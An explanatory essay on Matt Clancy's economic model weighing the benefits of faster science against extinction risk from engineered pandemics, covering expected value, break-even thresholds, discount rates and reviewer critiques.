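# Weighing Faster Science Against Extinction Risk When a Rare Bad Scenario Can Decide the Answer

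## The choice and how expected value adds up scenarios

Scientific research has made people richer and lengthened their lives, but it has also produced nuclear weapons. Economists who study innovation have mostly treated the weapons as an exception and assumed that more science is better. Advances in biology make that assumption harder to defend, because a small group, or even one person, may soon be able to engineer a virus deadlier than any in nature. Anyone deciding whether science should go faster has to weigh a long-established benefit against a small added chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

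The problem is sharpest in metascience, the work of making scientific institutions more productive, because better institutions speed up science in general rather than one chosen field. People who study the problem describe several possible scenarios, estimate how likely each one is, weight the effects of faster science in each by that probability, and add the results. The total can be negative even when a policy will very probably do good, in which case a careful funder should refuse it.

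### A funder who cannot choose the discoveries

Suppose a foundation has a billion dollars a year to spend. It could pay for research directly, or it could pay to make research work better. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) gives examples of the second option: randomised trials inside the agencies that fund science, new kinds of research organisation, training for programme managers, and teams that repeat important studies to see whether the results hold. This option is attractive because a relatively small amount of money could improve a lot of research. Clancy, who ran the innovation-policy programme at the American funder Open Philanthropy, illustrated this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Science costs about $360 billion a year, so a billion dollars that made all of it 10% more productive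 would be equivalent to another $36 billion for research.

Now suppose the grants make science move 10% faster, so that after ten years it is about a year ahead. Suppose too that year ten would otherwise have brought a cheap genetic-engineering tool that anyone could assemble from parts sold online. With the grants, the tool arrives in year nine. Its medical uses come a year early, and so does the chance for a malicious person to start a pandemic with it.

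The harm could go beyond one extra year of danger. In Clancy's example, advanced AI also arrives in year ten, from companies that the grants hardly affect, and brings a defence against engineered viruses. Without the grants, the tool would have appeared at the same time as the defence, but the grants make it arrive a year earlier, leaving the world unprotected for a year it might not survive. Faster science could also speed up defences, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

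As Clancy explained to 80,000 Hours, a funder who decided against faster science would give the money to something else, such as farm animal welfare, or try to influence which problems scientists choose. Nobody in this debate proposes slowing science by sabotaging peer review. Open Philanthropy has faced a version of this choice in its modelling of research spending. It sees value in speeding up innovation, but if today's research hastens a technology like advanced AI, it sees a stronger case for reducing that technology's long-term risks than for hastening it further.

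### Von Neumann's argument against sorting

An obvious reply is to fund the vaccines and not the weapons, and funders do try this. The strategy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones is called differential technological development. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) justified it on the grounds that advances in certain areas of science may be key to worsening the largest catastrophic risks or to dealing with them. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity and AI programmes choose their research grants with this in mind.

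Broad reforms offer no such control. A law that admits more skilled immigrants will select them by their qualifications, and no official will check whether each newcomer's next project is safe. Better peer review helps good virology along with good work in other fields. It is also hard to foresee what a technology will make possible. Clancy points to the demand for video games, which paid for chips that do many calculations in parallel. Those chips and the mass of text online made large language models possible. Teflon came out of work on refrigerators, and the Manhattan Project used it in seals.

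In *Can we survive technology?*, published in Fortune magazine, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that no one could suppress only the harmful part of technology. He had contributed to the bomb project at Los Alamos and had advised the US armed forces since 1940. He considered technology neutral because it gives people control over nature that they can use for any purpose. Anyone who learned enough to improve the climate, for example, would also know enough to wage climatic warfare. He argued that the branches of technology, and the sciences under them, depend on each other so closely that in the long run only a halt to all progress would suppress the harmful part. Useful and harmful techniques also lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the ...". As evidence, he noted that military secrecy keeps classified science apart from open science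 for perhaps five years, and he expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within ten.

He added two political obstacles to a ban. First, a forbidden technique is closely related to a permitted one and may have military value, so countries would gain by cheating and a ban would need worldwide enforcement. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. Second, prohibition went against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation, and he thought people would accept it only after the disasters it was meant to prevent. He saw "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" as the remaining option.

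Von Neumann's figures of half a decade and a decade are an insider's estimates, and he offered no data for them. They also leave more room for sorting useful technologies from harmful ones than his conclusion suggests. He granted that a lead of even a few years may be important in military matters. Clancy adds that if AI might transform society soon, several years in which the defence exists and the weapon does not could be very valuable. The political obstacles count against bans, but a foundation can fund other work without banning anything. The funder still faces a narrower problem, because sorting can gain some years, but speeding up science as a whole speeds up the harmful technologies too.

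### Scenarios, credences and the sum

The funder therefore has to judge the package without knowing what is in it. A *scenario*, or possible world, is one complete way things might be. It covers everything that affects the result and that the funder does not control, such as how dangerous the new tools are and whether more science can make them safe. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, which measures how strongly they believe it. Credences about unprecedented events are rough, and it is fair to ask whether they belong in a calculation at all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this well by pointing out that risk managers routinely work with contested numbers based on expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is just one of the options.

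The *expected value* of a policy is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the policy's gain or loss there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking in the sun without it, leaving it scores 4.4 against 4, so the walker should leave it. The choice changes even though the outcomes rank in the same order, because the distances between them are different. A funder therefore needs to know how much worse the bad scenarios are, not just how they rank.

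Suppose a policy to speed up science could lead to any of 100 equally likely worlds. Compared with what would have happened without the policy, it does 1 unit of good in each of 90 worlds and *L* units of harm in each of the other 10.

| Loss in each bad world (*L*) | Total from 90 good worlds | Total from 10 bad worlds | Sum | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +90 | −10 | +80 | +0.8 |
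| 5 | +90 | −50 | +40 | +0.4 |
| 9 | +90 | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | +90 | −200 | −110 | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | +90 | −10,000 | −9,910 | −99.1 |

The sum is zero at *L* = 9, the *break-even value*, where gains and losses are equal. For any larger *L*, the losses in the ten bad worlds outweigh the gains in the ninety good ones.

In general, let *p* be the probability of the bad worlds, *L* the loss in them and *G* the gain in the good ones. The bad worlds dominate when

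*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

A bad scenario with probability *p* outweighs the good one when its loss is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the gain. At a probability of 10% the loss has to be more than 9 times the gain, at 1% more than 99 times, and at one in a million more than 999,999 times. For a known gain *G* and loss *L*, the break-even probability is *G*/(*G* + *L*), which falls towards zero as *L* grows. Some probabilities are therefore too small to matter if the possible loss has a ceiling, but any probability above zero can matter if it doesn't. With more than two scenarios, the test weights each gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals.

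### Probably good and good in expectation

The policy turns out well in 90 worlds out of 100 in every row of the table, so "faster science is probably good" is true in all five. The funder should still refuse in the last two. A policy is *probably good* if it is more likely than not to help. It is *good in expectation* if the sum of its benefits and harms, weighted by probability, is above zero. Only the second test depends on how large the benefits and harms are.

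In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991) gives a medical case in which the right choice is not the one that would turn out best. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A would partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug available. If B instead cured nine patients in ten and killed the tenth, it would very probably be the best drug for this patient, but she still should not risk a death to treat a minor complaint.

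A natural objection to averaging over the hundred worlds is that only one of them will happen. Averages are a sensible guide for an insurer, who makes back the loss on one policy from the others, but a civilisation has no other histories to make up for a loss. The usual defence of expected value in one-off choices is a 1944 theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern about preferences among gambles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, if a person can rank all the gambles, ranks them without going in circles, and meets two further conditions, then that person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some measure of how good the outcomes are.

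One of the further conditions, Independence, requires people to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. The other, Continuity, implies that no outcome is so terrible that a person should refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. People will cross a street to pick up a $10 note even though a car might kill them, including many who at first reject Continuity and say they would not accept any risk of death for $10. The theorem guarantees that some measure of value exists, but a further argument has to show that this measure should be total human welfare, with a loss a thousand times larger counting a thousand times as much.

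### Doubt about the scenario and chance within it

Catastrophe only has to be somewhat more likely in the ten bad worlds, not certain. Suppose a funder gives 10% credence to the scenario "the new tools are very dangerous and science cannot help", in which the grants add a 1-in-5,000 chance of ending civilisation, a loss of 100,000 units. The expected harm in that scenario is 100,000/5,000 = 20 units. The grants still bring their ordinary gain of 1 unit, so the net loss is 19. Over all the worlds, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1. The policy therefore fails the test, even though it would almost certainly not end civilisation in the bad scenario.

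Two probabilities here are easy to confuse. The 10% is the funder's probability that the world is the dangerous kind, and the 1 in 5,000 is the chance of catastrophe if it is. Clancy's figure of about 6% is likewise the probability that we live in a world where faster science is not worth the risk, and should not be read as a 6% chance that science will kill everyone.

For a single choice, multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 50,000, but there are good reasons to keep them separate. Research, such as a better record of who forecasts well or a better understanding of defences, might move the 10% to 1% or to 50%, which would change the verdict. Such research will not reveal in advance whether the 1-in-5,000 event will happen. The bad scenario, if true, is also true for every grant and every year, so a funder cannot spread the risk by making many small grants.

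This separation matters even more when someone confidently calculates a tiny risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The paper concludes that a calculated probability is suspect when it is much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

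### Gain, risk and the worth of the future

Judging a policy of speeding up science requires three inputs. The first is how much people gain in income and health because discoveries come sooner. The second is how much the policy raises the chance of catastrophe, excluding danger that would have come anyway. If the policy makes a dangerous period start a year earlier without changing when it ends, the extra chance is roughly one year's worth of that period's risk. The third is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

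We can measure the future's worth in *world-years*, where one world-year is the total welfare of everyone now alive over one year. If the 1-unit gain in the example is a hundredth of a world-year, the future at stake, at 100,000 units, is worth 1,000 world-years. The break-even worth of the future is the gain divided by the extra risk, which is 0.01 ÷ (1/50,000) = 500 world-years. A funder who expects civilisation to last more than 500 years at its present population and living standards should turn the grants down. If the funder's credence in the dangerous scenario drops from 10% to 1%, the break-even worth rises to 5,000 world-years, and the same funder might well approve the grants. Clancy's model is more elaborate but ends in nearly the same division.

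The evidence for the three inputs is very uneven. Decades of statistics on income and life expectancy help estimate the gain. The risk must be estimated from forecasts of something that has not occurred. The worth of the future depends on a guess about how long civilisation would otherwise last and on a moral view of how much the welfare of people not yet born should count. Analysts often leave the most doubtful input open and solve for its break-even value, so that readers can compare it with their own estimate. Clancy solves for the worth of the future, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) solves for the extinction risk at which a planner would be indifferent between a future with transformative AI and one without it.

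## An economic model of what a year of science gains and risks

Clancy values a year of science by comparing two histories. In the status quo, research carries on. In the alternative, science stops everywhere for twelve months and then resumes, which somewhat delays both later discoveries and the knowledge of how to build dangerous viruses. Clancy adds up the welfare of everyone alive now or in the future under each history and takes the difference. The pause is only a way to measure the value of science. It is useful to a metascience funder only if the extra science a grant buys is about as beneficial and as dangerous as average science, as Clancy assumes.

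The danger comes from the *time of perils*, a period in which small groups or even individuals can engineer and release deadly viruses. Once it begins, everyone faces an extra chance *d* each year of dying in a biological catastrophe. Clancy assumes it begins in 2038 and lasts until civilisation changes fundamentally. A one-year pause delays the start by a year, and all of the pause's benefits come from that delay.

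### Income and years of life on one scale

Science makes people richer and also lengthens their lives, so the model needs a common unit for the two. Clancy gives each living person a yearly utility of

u = 2 + ln(y / y₀)

where y is average income in that year, y₀ is average income today and ln is the natural logarithm. A dead person has a utility of zero. Because of the logarithm, equal percentage rises in income add equal amounts of utility. Doubling everyone's income adds 0.69, and doubling it again adds another 0.69. The 2 comes from Open Philanthropy's rate of exchange between health and money, under which saving one healthy year of life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year.

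The formula makes a year of life worth more when people are richer, which Clancy concedes is undesirable. This matters little here, because the model gives everyone alive in a given year the same income and discounts later years steeply enough that the lives of rich future people never count for more than lives today.

Clancy estimates how much income a year of science adds by supposing that science stops for a year. American income per person grows about 2% a year, and Clancy credits half of that to new technology. About 24% of patents cite a scientific article. These patents are worth roughly a quarter more than others, so they account for about 30% of the value of new technology. Inventors could keep using existing science during the pause, so Clancy supposes that progress on this group would fall by half. Another 50% of inventions depend on science indirectly, through earlier patents,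 and Clancy supposes that progress on these would slow by a fifth. The first slowdown cuts technological growth by 15% and the second by 10%, so it drops from 1% to 0.75% for one year, and incomes stay 0.25% lower from then on. The patent shares come from data, but the sizes of the two slowdowns are guesses.

The health figure is based on global life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years each year. Clancy attributes half of the rise directly to science and half to economic growth. Science produces about an eighth of that growth, so its total share of the rise is 56%. A year of science therefore adds about 0.19 years to the average life, or 0.26%. The evidence for the split is thin. Studies of deaths among children under five attribute 68–80% of the improvement to "technical progress", but that term covers whatever income, schooling and doctors do not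 explain.

### A parent, a child and a grandchild

Clancy uses a small example to show roughly what the full model's result is. A parent knows that the time of perils will begin on the day their child is born. They cannot prevent it, but they can delay it by a year by stopping science for a year.

Let each person's lifetime be worth *U*. Letting science go ahead exposes the child to one extra year of peril, with a chance *d* of death. A child who dies leaves no grandchild, so two lifetimes are at stake and the expected cost is 2*dU*. The benefits of science spread slowly, so only the grandchild receives them. If higher income raises the value of the grandchild's life by a proportion *x* and better health raises it by *y*, the benefit is about (*x* + *y*)*U*. The parent should let science go ahead when

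2dU < (x + y)U

and the break-even risk is (*x* + *y*)/2.

A year of life is worth 2 at today's income, and 0.25% more income adds 0.0025 to that value, so *x* is 0.125%. The gain in lifespan makes *y* 0.261%. The break-even risk is half the sum of *x* and *y*, or about 0.2% a year. Clancy doubts that either input is wrong by much more than a factor of two, and errors up to that size would put the break-even between 0.1% and 0.4%.

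The answer depends on how far ahead the parent looks. If they also care about a great-grandchild, three lifetimes are at risk and two benefit, so the break-even rises to 0.26%. Adding another generation raises it to 0.29%. It always stays below *x* + *y*, about 0.39%, because the child bears the risk without benefiting. This assumes that the benefits of one year's science last through every later generation. If they fade, looking further ahead makes science look worse.

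### Slow benefits and a world that may stop being predictable

The full model replaces the family with the world's population and adds realistic delays. A discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in a country like the United States, judging by correlations between research spending and later productivity and by patents' citations of scientific papers. Reaching the average person takes much longer. World income per person trails the leading scientific countries by about 60 years, and world life expectancy trails them by about 48. Clancy takes the midpoint, 54 years, and adds it to the 20, for a total delay of 74 years between the research and its typical benefit. An engineered virus would cross borders in weeks or months, so the model has no matching delay for the harm.

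Over 74 years the world could change so much that projections from past growth become useless. Clancy calls the period in which past trends still help to predict what policies will do an *epistemic regime*, and assumes a 2% chance each year that the present one ends. It could end in explosive growth driven by AI, in extinction, in nuclear war, or simply in a world too unfamiliar to forecast. Total expected welfare is then

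V = Σ [ pᵗ × n(t) × u(t) + (1 − pᵗ) × n′(t) × u′(t) ]

summed over all future years *t*. Here *p* is 0.98, the chance of remaining in the regime for another year, and so has nothing to do with the probability of a bad scenario. The number of people alive is n(t), and u(t) is the utility of each. The primed letters stand for the same quantities once the regime has ended.

Clancy at first assumes that a pause in science affects neither the date of the exit nor life afterwards. The primed terms are then equal in both histories, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms give each future year a weight of 0.98ᵗ, as a 2% discount rate would. Clancy justifies this weighting by uncertainty about a policy's effects, and would count the welfare of future people fully if the effects on them were certain.

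This discount, together with the delays, greatly affects the result. The regime has a 74% chance of lasting until the time of perils begins in year 15, but only a 22% chance of lasting until the benefits arrive in year 74. The 22% would rise to 86% if the yearly chance of exit were 0.2%, and fall to about 2% if it were 5%.

Clancy built the 2% annual exit rate from three parts. The largest is 1.6% for transformative AI, equivalent to a 27.5% chance by 2043, which is the midpoint of the 10–45% range an Open Philanthropy panel gave in 2023. Clancy adds 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, and 0.3% for a major economic break, because productivity growth has changed course about once in the three centuries since 1700. Forecasts from the tournament that also supplies the model's risk figures would imply an exit rate of only 0.05–0.7%.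 Clancy regards 2% as conservative in that it favours the pause.

### The return when extinction is left out

Clancy solved two versions of the model. The simple one can be worked by hand, but it requires the awkward assumption that a one-year pause permanently lowers population growth from 0.6% to 0.5967%. Tiny differences in growth compound over centuries into large differences in population, so this version overstates how much science improves health. It also counts a person who is never born as a loss equal to a person who dies early.

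The realistic-health version of the model, which Clancy solved with a computer program, fixes the number of births each year, so a pause can do harm only through early deaths. It uses American actuarial tables for people born between 1900 and 2100 and assumes that medical progress slows over time. A twelve-month pause sets health back by about seven months. The modeled population levels off at around 13 billion after several centuries, by which time everyone lives to 120.

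Clancy expresses the results in multiples of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The two risk levels above zero come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where biosecurity specialists debated with *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

| Extra yearly chance of death (*d*) | Earlier danger | Income | Health | Health and income combined | Total |
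|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39 | 25 | 5 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | −1 | 39 | 25 | 5 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (domain experts) | −18 | 39 | 23 | 4 | 48 |
| 0.1315% (break-even) | −61 | 37 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The column for earlier danger shows the welfare lost between the start of the perils and the arrival of the benefits because the perils start a year sooner. The combined column accounts for longer lives being worth more when people are richer.

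Using the superforecasters' risk estimates, a year of science produces about 490 million units of utility, as much as everyone alive today would get from eleven more days of life. A dollar given to someone on $50,000 raises their income by one part in 50,000, which is worth 0.00002 units. It would take about $24 trillion in such gifts to do as much good as the year of science, or about 68 times the $360 billion that the science costs. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy rounded this to $70 of social value for each dollar of science. At that rate, the billion-dollar programme that makes all science 10% more productive would produce about $2.5 trillion of value a year.

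Deaths alone do not change this result, because the experts' figure is under a third of the break-even death rate and the superforecasters' is about a sixtieth. Covid-19 killed around 10 million people in 2021, or 0.13% of the world's population. Engineered pandemics would have to kill at about that rate every year for a pause to be worthwhile.

The simple version gives much larger totals, at 331 with no peril, 326 on the superforecasters' risks and 239 on the experts', but its break-even is only slightly higher, at 0.1545%. The two break-evens are close because the realistic version reduces both the benefits of science and the harm from the perils starting a year earlier. People born after the perils begin spend their whole lives in them, with or without a year's delay. Moving the start of the perils from 15 years away to next year also makes little difference, lowering the simple version's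 total from 239 to 227 on the experts' risks and barely changing it on the superforecasters'. The size of the return is therefore quite uncertain, but it is clearly positive as long as civilisation survives.

### Adding extinction

A catastrophe that ended civilisation would also destroy whatever was to come after the present regime. Those later years no longer cancel between the two histories, because an earlier time of perils makes it less likely that anyone reaches them. Let d_x be the annual extinction risk during the time of perils, which is part of the wider risk *d*, and let *F* be the value of everything that follows the present regime. Clancy's equation 5 then reads

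Net value of a year of science = [V(science) − V(pause)] − d_x × (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − d_x)) × F

The bracket is the gain from the model without extinction, and the rest is the penalty. Civilisation faces one extra year in which it may end, with probability d_x, and if it ends, it loses its chance of reaching *F*, which is the fraction in the middle. In each year of the perils, civilisation has a probability 1 − *p* of passing into the next regime, and it gets another chance each year that it survives and stays in the present regime.

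With *p* at 0.98, the fraction is 0.99 using the experts' estimate of extinction risk and even closer to 1 using the superforecasters'. The penalty is therefore almost exactly d_x × *F*, and the break-even value of the future is close to the gain divided by the extra risk, as in the arithmetic for a single grant. Clancy measures *F* in world-years.

| Annual extinction risk (d_x) | Health model | Gain from a year of science (world-years) | Break-even worth of the future (world-years) | Equivalent discount rate |
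|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016% (superforecasters) | Realistic | 0.030 | 18,967 | 0.05% |
| 0.00016% (superforecasters) | Simple | 0.146 | 90,964 | 0.02% |
| 0.02286% (domain experts) | Realistic | 0.021 | 95 | 1.4% |
| 0.02286% (domain experts) | Simple | 0.107 | 472 | 0.45% |

Switching health models changes the break-even by a factor of about five, while switching forecasters changes it by a factor of about 200. Most of that second difference comes from the two extinction risks, 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 4,375, which differ by a factor of 143.

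Equation 5 ignores the chance that the regime ends in the fifteen years before the perils begin, in which case the extra year of danger never comes. At Clancy's own rate of 2% a year, that chance is 26%. Including it would help the case for science by raising every break-even by about a third, which is small compared with the gap between the forecasters.

Whether 19,000 world-years is a lot depends on what one expects of the future. Clancy cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who once said that some 10 billion people would go on living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view would worry about extinction given the experts' risk estimates, but perhaps not given the superforecasters'. The threshold is lower if people get richer. If they became ten times richer than today, each year of their lives would be worth 2.2 times as much, and a future of about 10,000 years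 would be enough to make faster science not worth the risk, even by the superforecasters' estimates.

### The same thresholds as discount rates

Economists are more used to discount rates than to world-years, so Clancy also converts one into the other. Suppose that after the present regime population stays constant, income grows by 1% a year, and each year counts for slightly less than the one before, at a constant discount rate *r*. In world-years, the future is then worth

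1/r + 0.005 × (1 − r)/r²

The first term is the value of continuing at today's standard of living. The second is the value added by growth, where 0.005 is 1% growth divided by the baseline utility of 2. The total equals the break-even value of 18,967 at a discount rate of 0.054%, and the break-even value of 95 at a rate of 1.42%. In each case, anyone with a lower discount rate values the future above the break-even and should prefer the pause.

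A constant discount rate can be read as a constant yearly chance of human extinction. A rate of 1.4% then implies an even chance of extinction within about 49 years, and a rate of 0.054% implies an even chance within about 1,280 years. Under the experts' risk estimates, moderate confidence in humanity's survival is therefore enough to oppose faster science.

The discount rates that analysts use fall between the two. Tom Davidson's 2022 study of the social returns to productivity used a rate of 0.2%, which makes the future worth about 1,750 world-years. That is well above the break-even value in both models using the experts' estimate of the risk, and well below it in both using the superforecasters' estimate. The lowest long-run rate in the American government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis is 1.1%, which makes the future worth about 130 world-years. Using the experts' estimate,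 that is enough to favour a pause in the realistic model but not in the simple one.

Clancy gives a yearly discount factor of 0.99526 alongside the 1.4%, but that factor corresponds to a rate of 0.47% and a future worth 432 world-years. It is left over from the first version of the report, from December 2023, in which 432 was the break-even. That version put the thresholds at 66,500–178,000 world-years using the superforecasters' risk estimates and roughly 400–1,000 using the experts'. The May 2024 revision lowered them to the figures in the table.

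The executive summary still gives figures from before the revision: a return of about 230 times the benchmark (now about 70), a tolerable death rate of 0.2–0.5% a year (now 0.13–0.15%) and a break-even future of 400 years (now 95 to 472). The revision weakened the case for faster science. In the realistic model, the value of the future at which faster science stops being worthwhile is now less than a third of what it was.

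### What the reviewers disputed

The Unjournal, which pays experts to review research in public, published its assessments of the report in late 2024, including Mike Hinge's *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024) and Gregory Lewis's *Evaluation 3 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024). Clancy replied that December in *Authors’ response to Unjournal evaluations of “The Returns to Science”* (2024). According to The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, the reviewers shared three main criticisms. They were not persuaded that superforecasters deserve more trust than domain experts, they found the discount rate inconsistent and poorly justified, and they thought the report neglected the risks of AI while counting all the benefits of science.

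The complaint about forecasters does not apply to the model itself. Clancy reports every main result for both groups and prefers the superforecasters only in the closing judgement, which is where the 6% figure comes from.

The discount rate is a more serious matter. Clancy stops counting the benefits of science once the regime ends, since nobody can say whether they persist, but counts the loss from extinction for as long as the future would have lasted. If the benefits persisted too, a permanent 0.25% rise in income would, at today's living standards, add 0.125% to the welfare of every future year, while an extra extinction risk of 0.02286% would reduce that welfare by an expected 0.02286%. The gain would exceed the loss however long the future was, even on the experts' figures, so there would be no break-even point.

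Clancy assumes that welfare after the regime ends does not depend on whether science went faster, because a policy's effects after that point are too hard to forecast. Extinction is the one exception, since it would leave nobody to enter the next regime. The whole extinction result depends on this assumption, so a reader who expects today's discoveries to leave people permanently better off should give equation 5 less weight.

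On AI, the reviewers are right that the model counts gains from all of science but perils only from biology. AI enters mainly as the most likely way for the regime to end, and in the model a pause in science does not change when AI arrives. Clancy defends this on the grounds that basic science does not seem to be holding AI back at present. If that is wrong, a year of science also brings forward whatever danger AI poses. At Davidson's 0.2% discount rate, the gain from a year of science is cancelled once that year adds about 1 in 58,000 to the chance of extinction from all causes together. The superforecasters' estimate of the biological risk alone is about a tenth of that threshold, and the experts' estimate is thirteen times the threshold.

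If AI advances independently of science, that can also favour faster science. If the knowledge needed for engineered pandemics is already in print and AI will make it usable even if science pauses, a pause no longer delays the time of perils, and the penalty in equation 5 disappears.

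## Models of whether faster science shortens or lengthens the danger

Clancy's extinction penalty depends on three assumptions: that science determines when the time of perils begins, that it does not change how dangerous each year is, and that something else ends the perils. Clancy also works out what happens if each assumption is wrong. Growth economists have asked the same question in more general models, and their answers depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

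### If the dangerous knowledge already exists

A pause in science would not delay the time of perils if it has already begun, or if attackers lack only AI that can help them use published research. Clancy uses the simple health model to calculate the return to a year of science in this "too late" scenario, and compares it with the return in a scenario where the perils start next year unless science pauses. The returns are again multiples of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000.

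| Extra yearly chance of death | Return if a pause would delay the perils | Return if it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 331 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 325 | 330 |
| 0.0385% (domain experts) | 227 | 305 |
| 0.132% | 0 | 251 |

The return still falls as the danger rises, because people who die in a pandemic gain nothing from later discoveries, but it stays above zero unless death is certain. Since there is no extinction penalty either, the funder no longer needs to know what the future is worth.

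The answer then depends on whether an attacker needs further discoveries in basic biology. Clancy cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, not access to materials. AI could make that work easier without any new science. But the scenario treats the danger as a single step. If published work is enough to make a virus that kills 1% of humanity but not one that could end civilisation, a pause would still delay the worse virus.

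### How large a cut in risk pays for an extra year

Better research institutions might bring the perils forward and also make them milder. Suppose the perils begin now unless science pauses for a year. The present regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, so the perils last 50 years on average. With the pause they last 49, because there is a 2% chance that the regime ends before they start. If better science lowers the yearly extinction risk by a fraction *c* throughout, the two histories are equally dangerous when

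50 × (1 − c) × d_x = 49 × d_x

which gives *c* = 2%. This ignores the small chance that extinction itself cuts the period short. Clancy's exact condition allows for it and also comes to about 2%. (The formula in the report has a minus sign where the algebra requires a plus, but the difference is negligible.)

Clancy supposes that a year of science reduces the new danger by 0.26%, the same proportion by which it reduces ordinary mortality. That is roughly an eighth of the reduction needed. In the realistic health model, the break-even value of the future rises only from 95 to 111 world-years using the experts' risk estimates, and from 18,967 to 22,246 using the superforecasters'.

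The 2% comes directly from the assumed annual chance that the regime ends. If that chance were 0.2%, the perils would last 500 years on average, and a lasting cut of about 0.2% would offset the extra year, so Clancy's benchmark would be enough. The tournament forecasts imply an annual chance between 0.05% and 0.7%, and the benchmark is enough at the low end of that range but not at the high end. A cut that faded after ten years would have to be about 10% in each of those years.

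Clancy gives a reason to expect faster science to favour defence. Large organisations can afford a new technology some *T* years before small groups can. If the stock of capabilities grows at a rate *g*, and shares *s* and *o* of them are useful for defence and attack, then

defensive capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = s(1 + g)ᵀ / o

so faster growth widens the defenders' lead. With a lead of 20 years, raising growth from 2% to 2.2% improves the ratio by 4%. This assumes that only small groups attack, and the advantage vanishes if AI gives them everything that governments have. The ratio is also a poor measure of safety, because a single virus with no countermeasure could be enough.

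### Racing to safety, with dates

Science might also end the danger, for instance through vaccines that doctors can design and distribute within weeks. Clancy argues that people spend less time in danger if faster science brings forward both its beginning and its end at similar rates. Whether that is right depends on the kind of speed-up. Suppose the danger would otherwise run from year 10 to year 30.

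| Pace of science | If science ends the danger | If something else ends it in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Years 10 to 30: 20 years | Years 10 to 30: 20 years |
| One year gained, once | Years 9 to 29: 20 years | Years 9 to 30: 21 years |
| 10% faster from now on | Years 9.1 to 27.3: 18.2 years | Years 9.1 to 30: 20.9 years |
| Twice as fast from now on | Years 5 to 15: 10 years | Years 5 to 30: 25 years |

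If scientific progress is what ends the dangerous period, a permanent increase in the pace of science shortens that period, while a one-off gain only moves it to earlier dates. Clancy's model is used to estimate the value of one extra year of science, a one-off gain. Assuming that science ends the danger therefore removes the penalty for that year but does not turn it into a benefit. To shorten the dangerous period, a metascience programme would have to speed up research permanently.

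Faster science lengthens the danger if something other than science ends it. At the experts' extinction risk of 0.02286% a year, 20 years of danger carry a 0.46% chance of extinction. Doubling the speed of science lowers that chance to 0.23% in the first column and raises it to 0.57% in the second.

Both kinds of ending may be possible. If science would end the danger after 20 years, but the regime also has its 2% chance of ending each year, the expected exposure is about 13.4 years. Doubling the speed of science lowers it to 8.2 years. Gaining a single year raises it slightly, to 13.7, because the danger starts earlier, when the regime is more likely to still be in place. The calculation also assumes that people can put defences in place as fast as scientists discover them. If building and distributing the defences takes ten of the thirty years, doubling the speed of research alone moves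 the danger to years 5 to 20, and exposure falls by a quarter instead of half.

There is good evidence that researchers turn towards new threats. Clancy cites a comparison of 107 disease categories in which spending by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, roughly followed the number of deaths. The agency's budgets usually change slowly, but its institute for infectious diseases grew much faster than the others between 1980 and 2010. Most of that growth came in two bursts, in response to AIDS in the 1980s and in anticipation of bioterrorism in the 2000s. Covid-19 was the subject of more clinical trials in 2020 than even its potential death toll would predict, based on the pattern across 75 other diseases. About 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned it.

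These cases are better evidence of effort than of success. Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year, but effective combination therapy for AIDS took about fifteen years from the first reported cases. Both responses also came after people had begun to die, and a response that late would not help if the first engineered pandemic ended civilisation. The tournament forecasts are somewhat reassuring because they imply that a survivable warning is much likelier to come first. In each year of the perils, a pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity is about 25 times as likely as extinction on the experts' figures, and about 500 times as likely on the superforecasters'.

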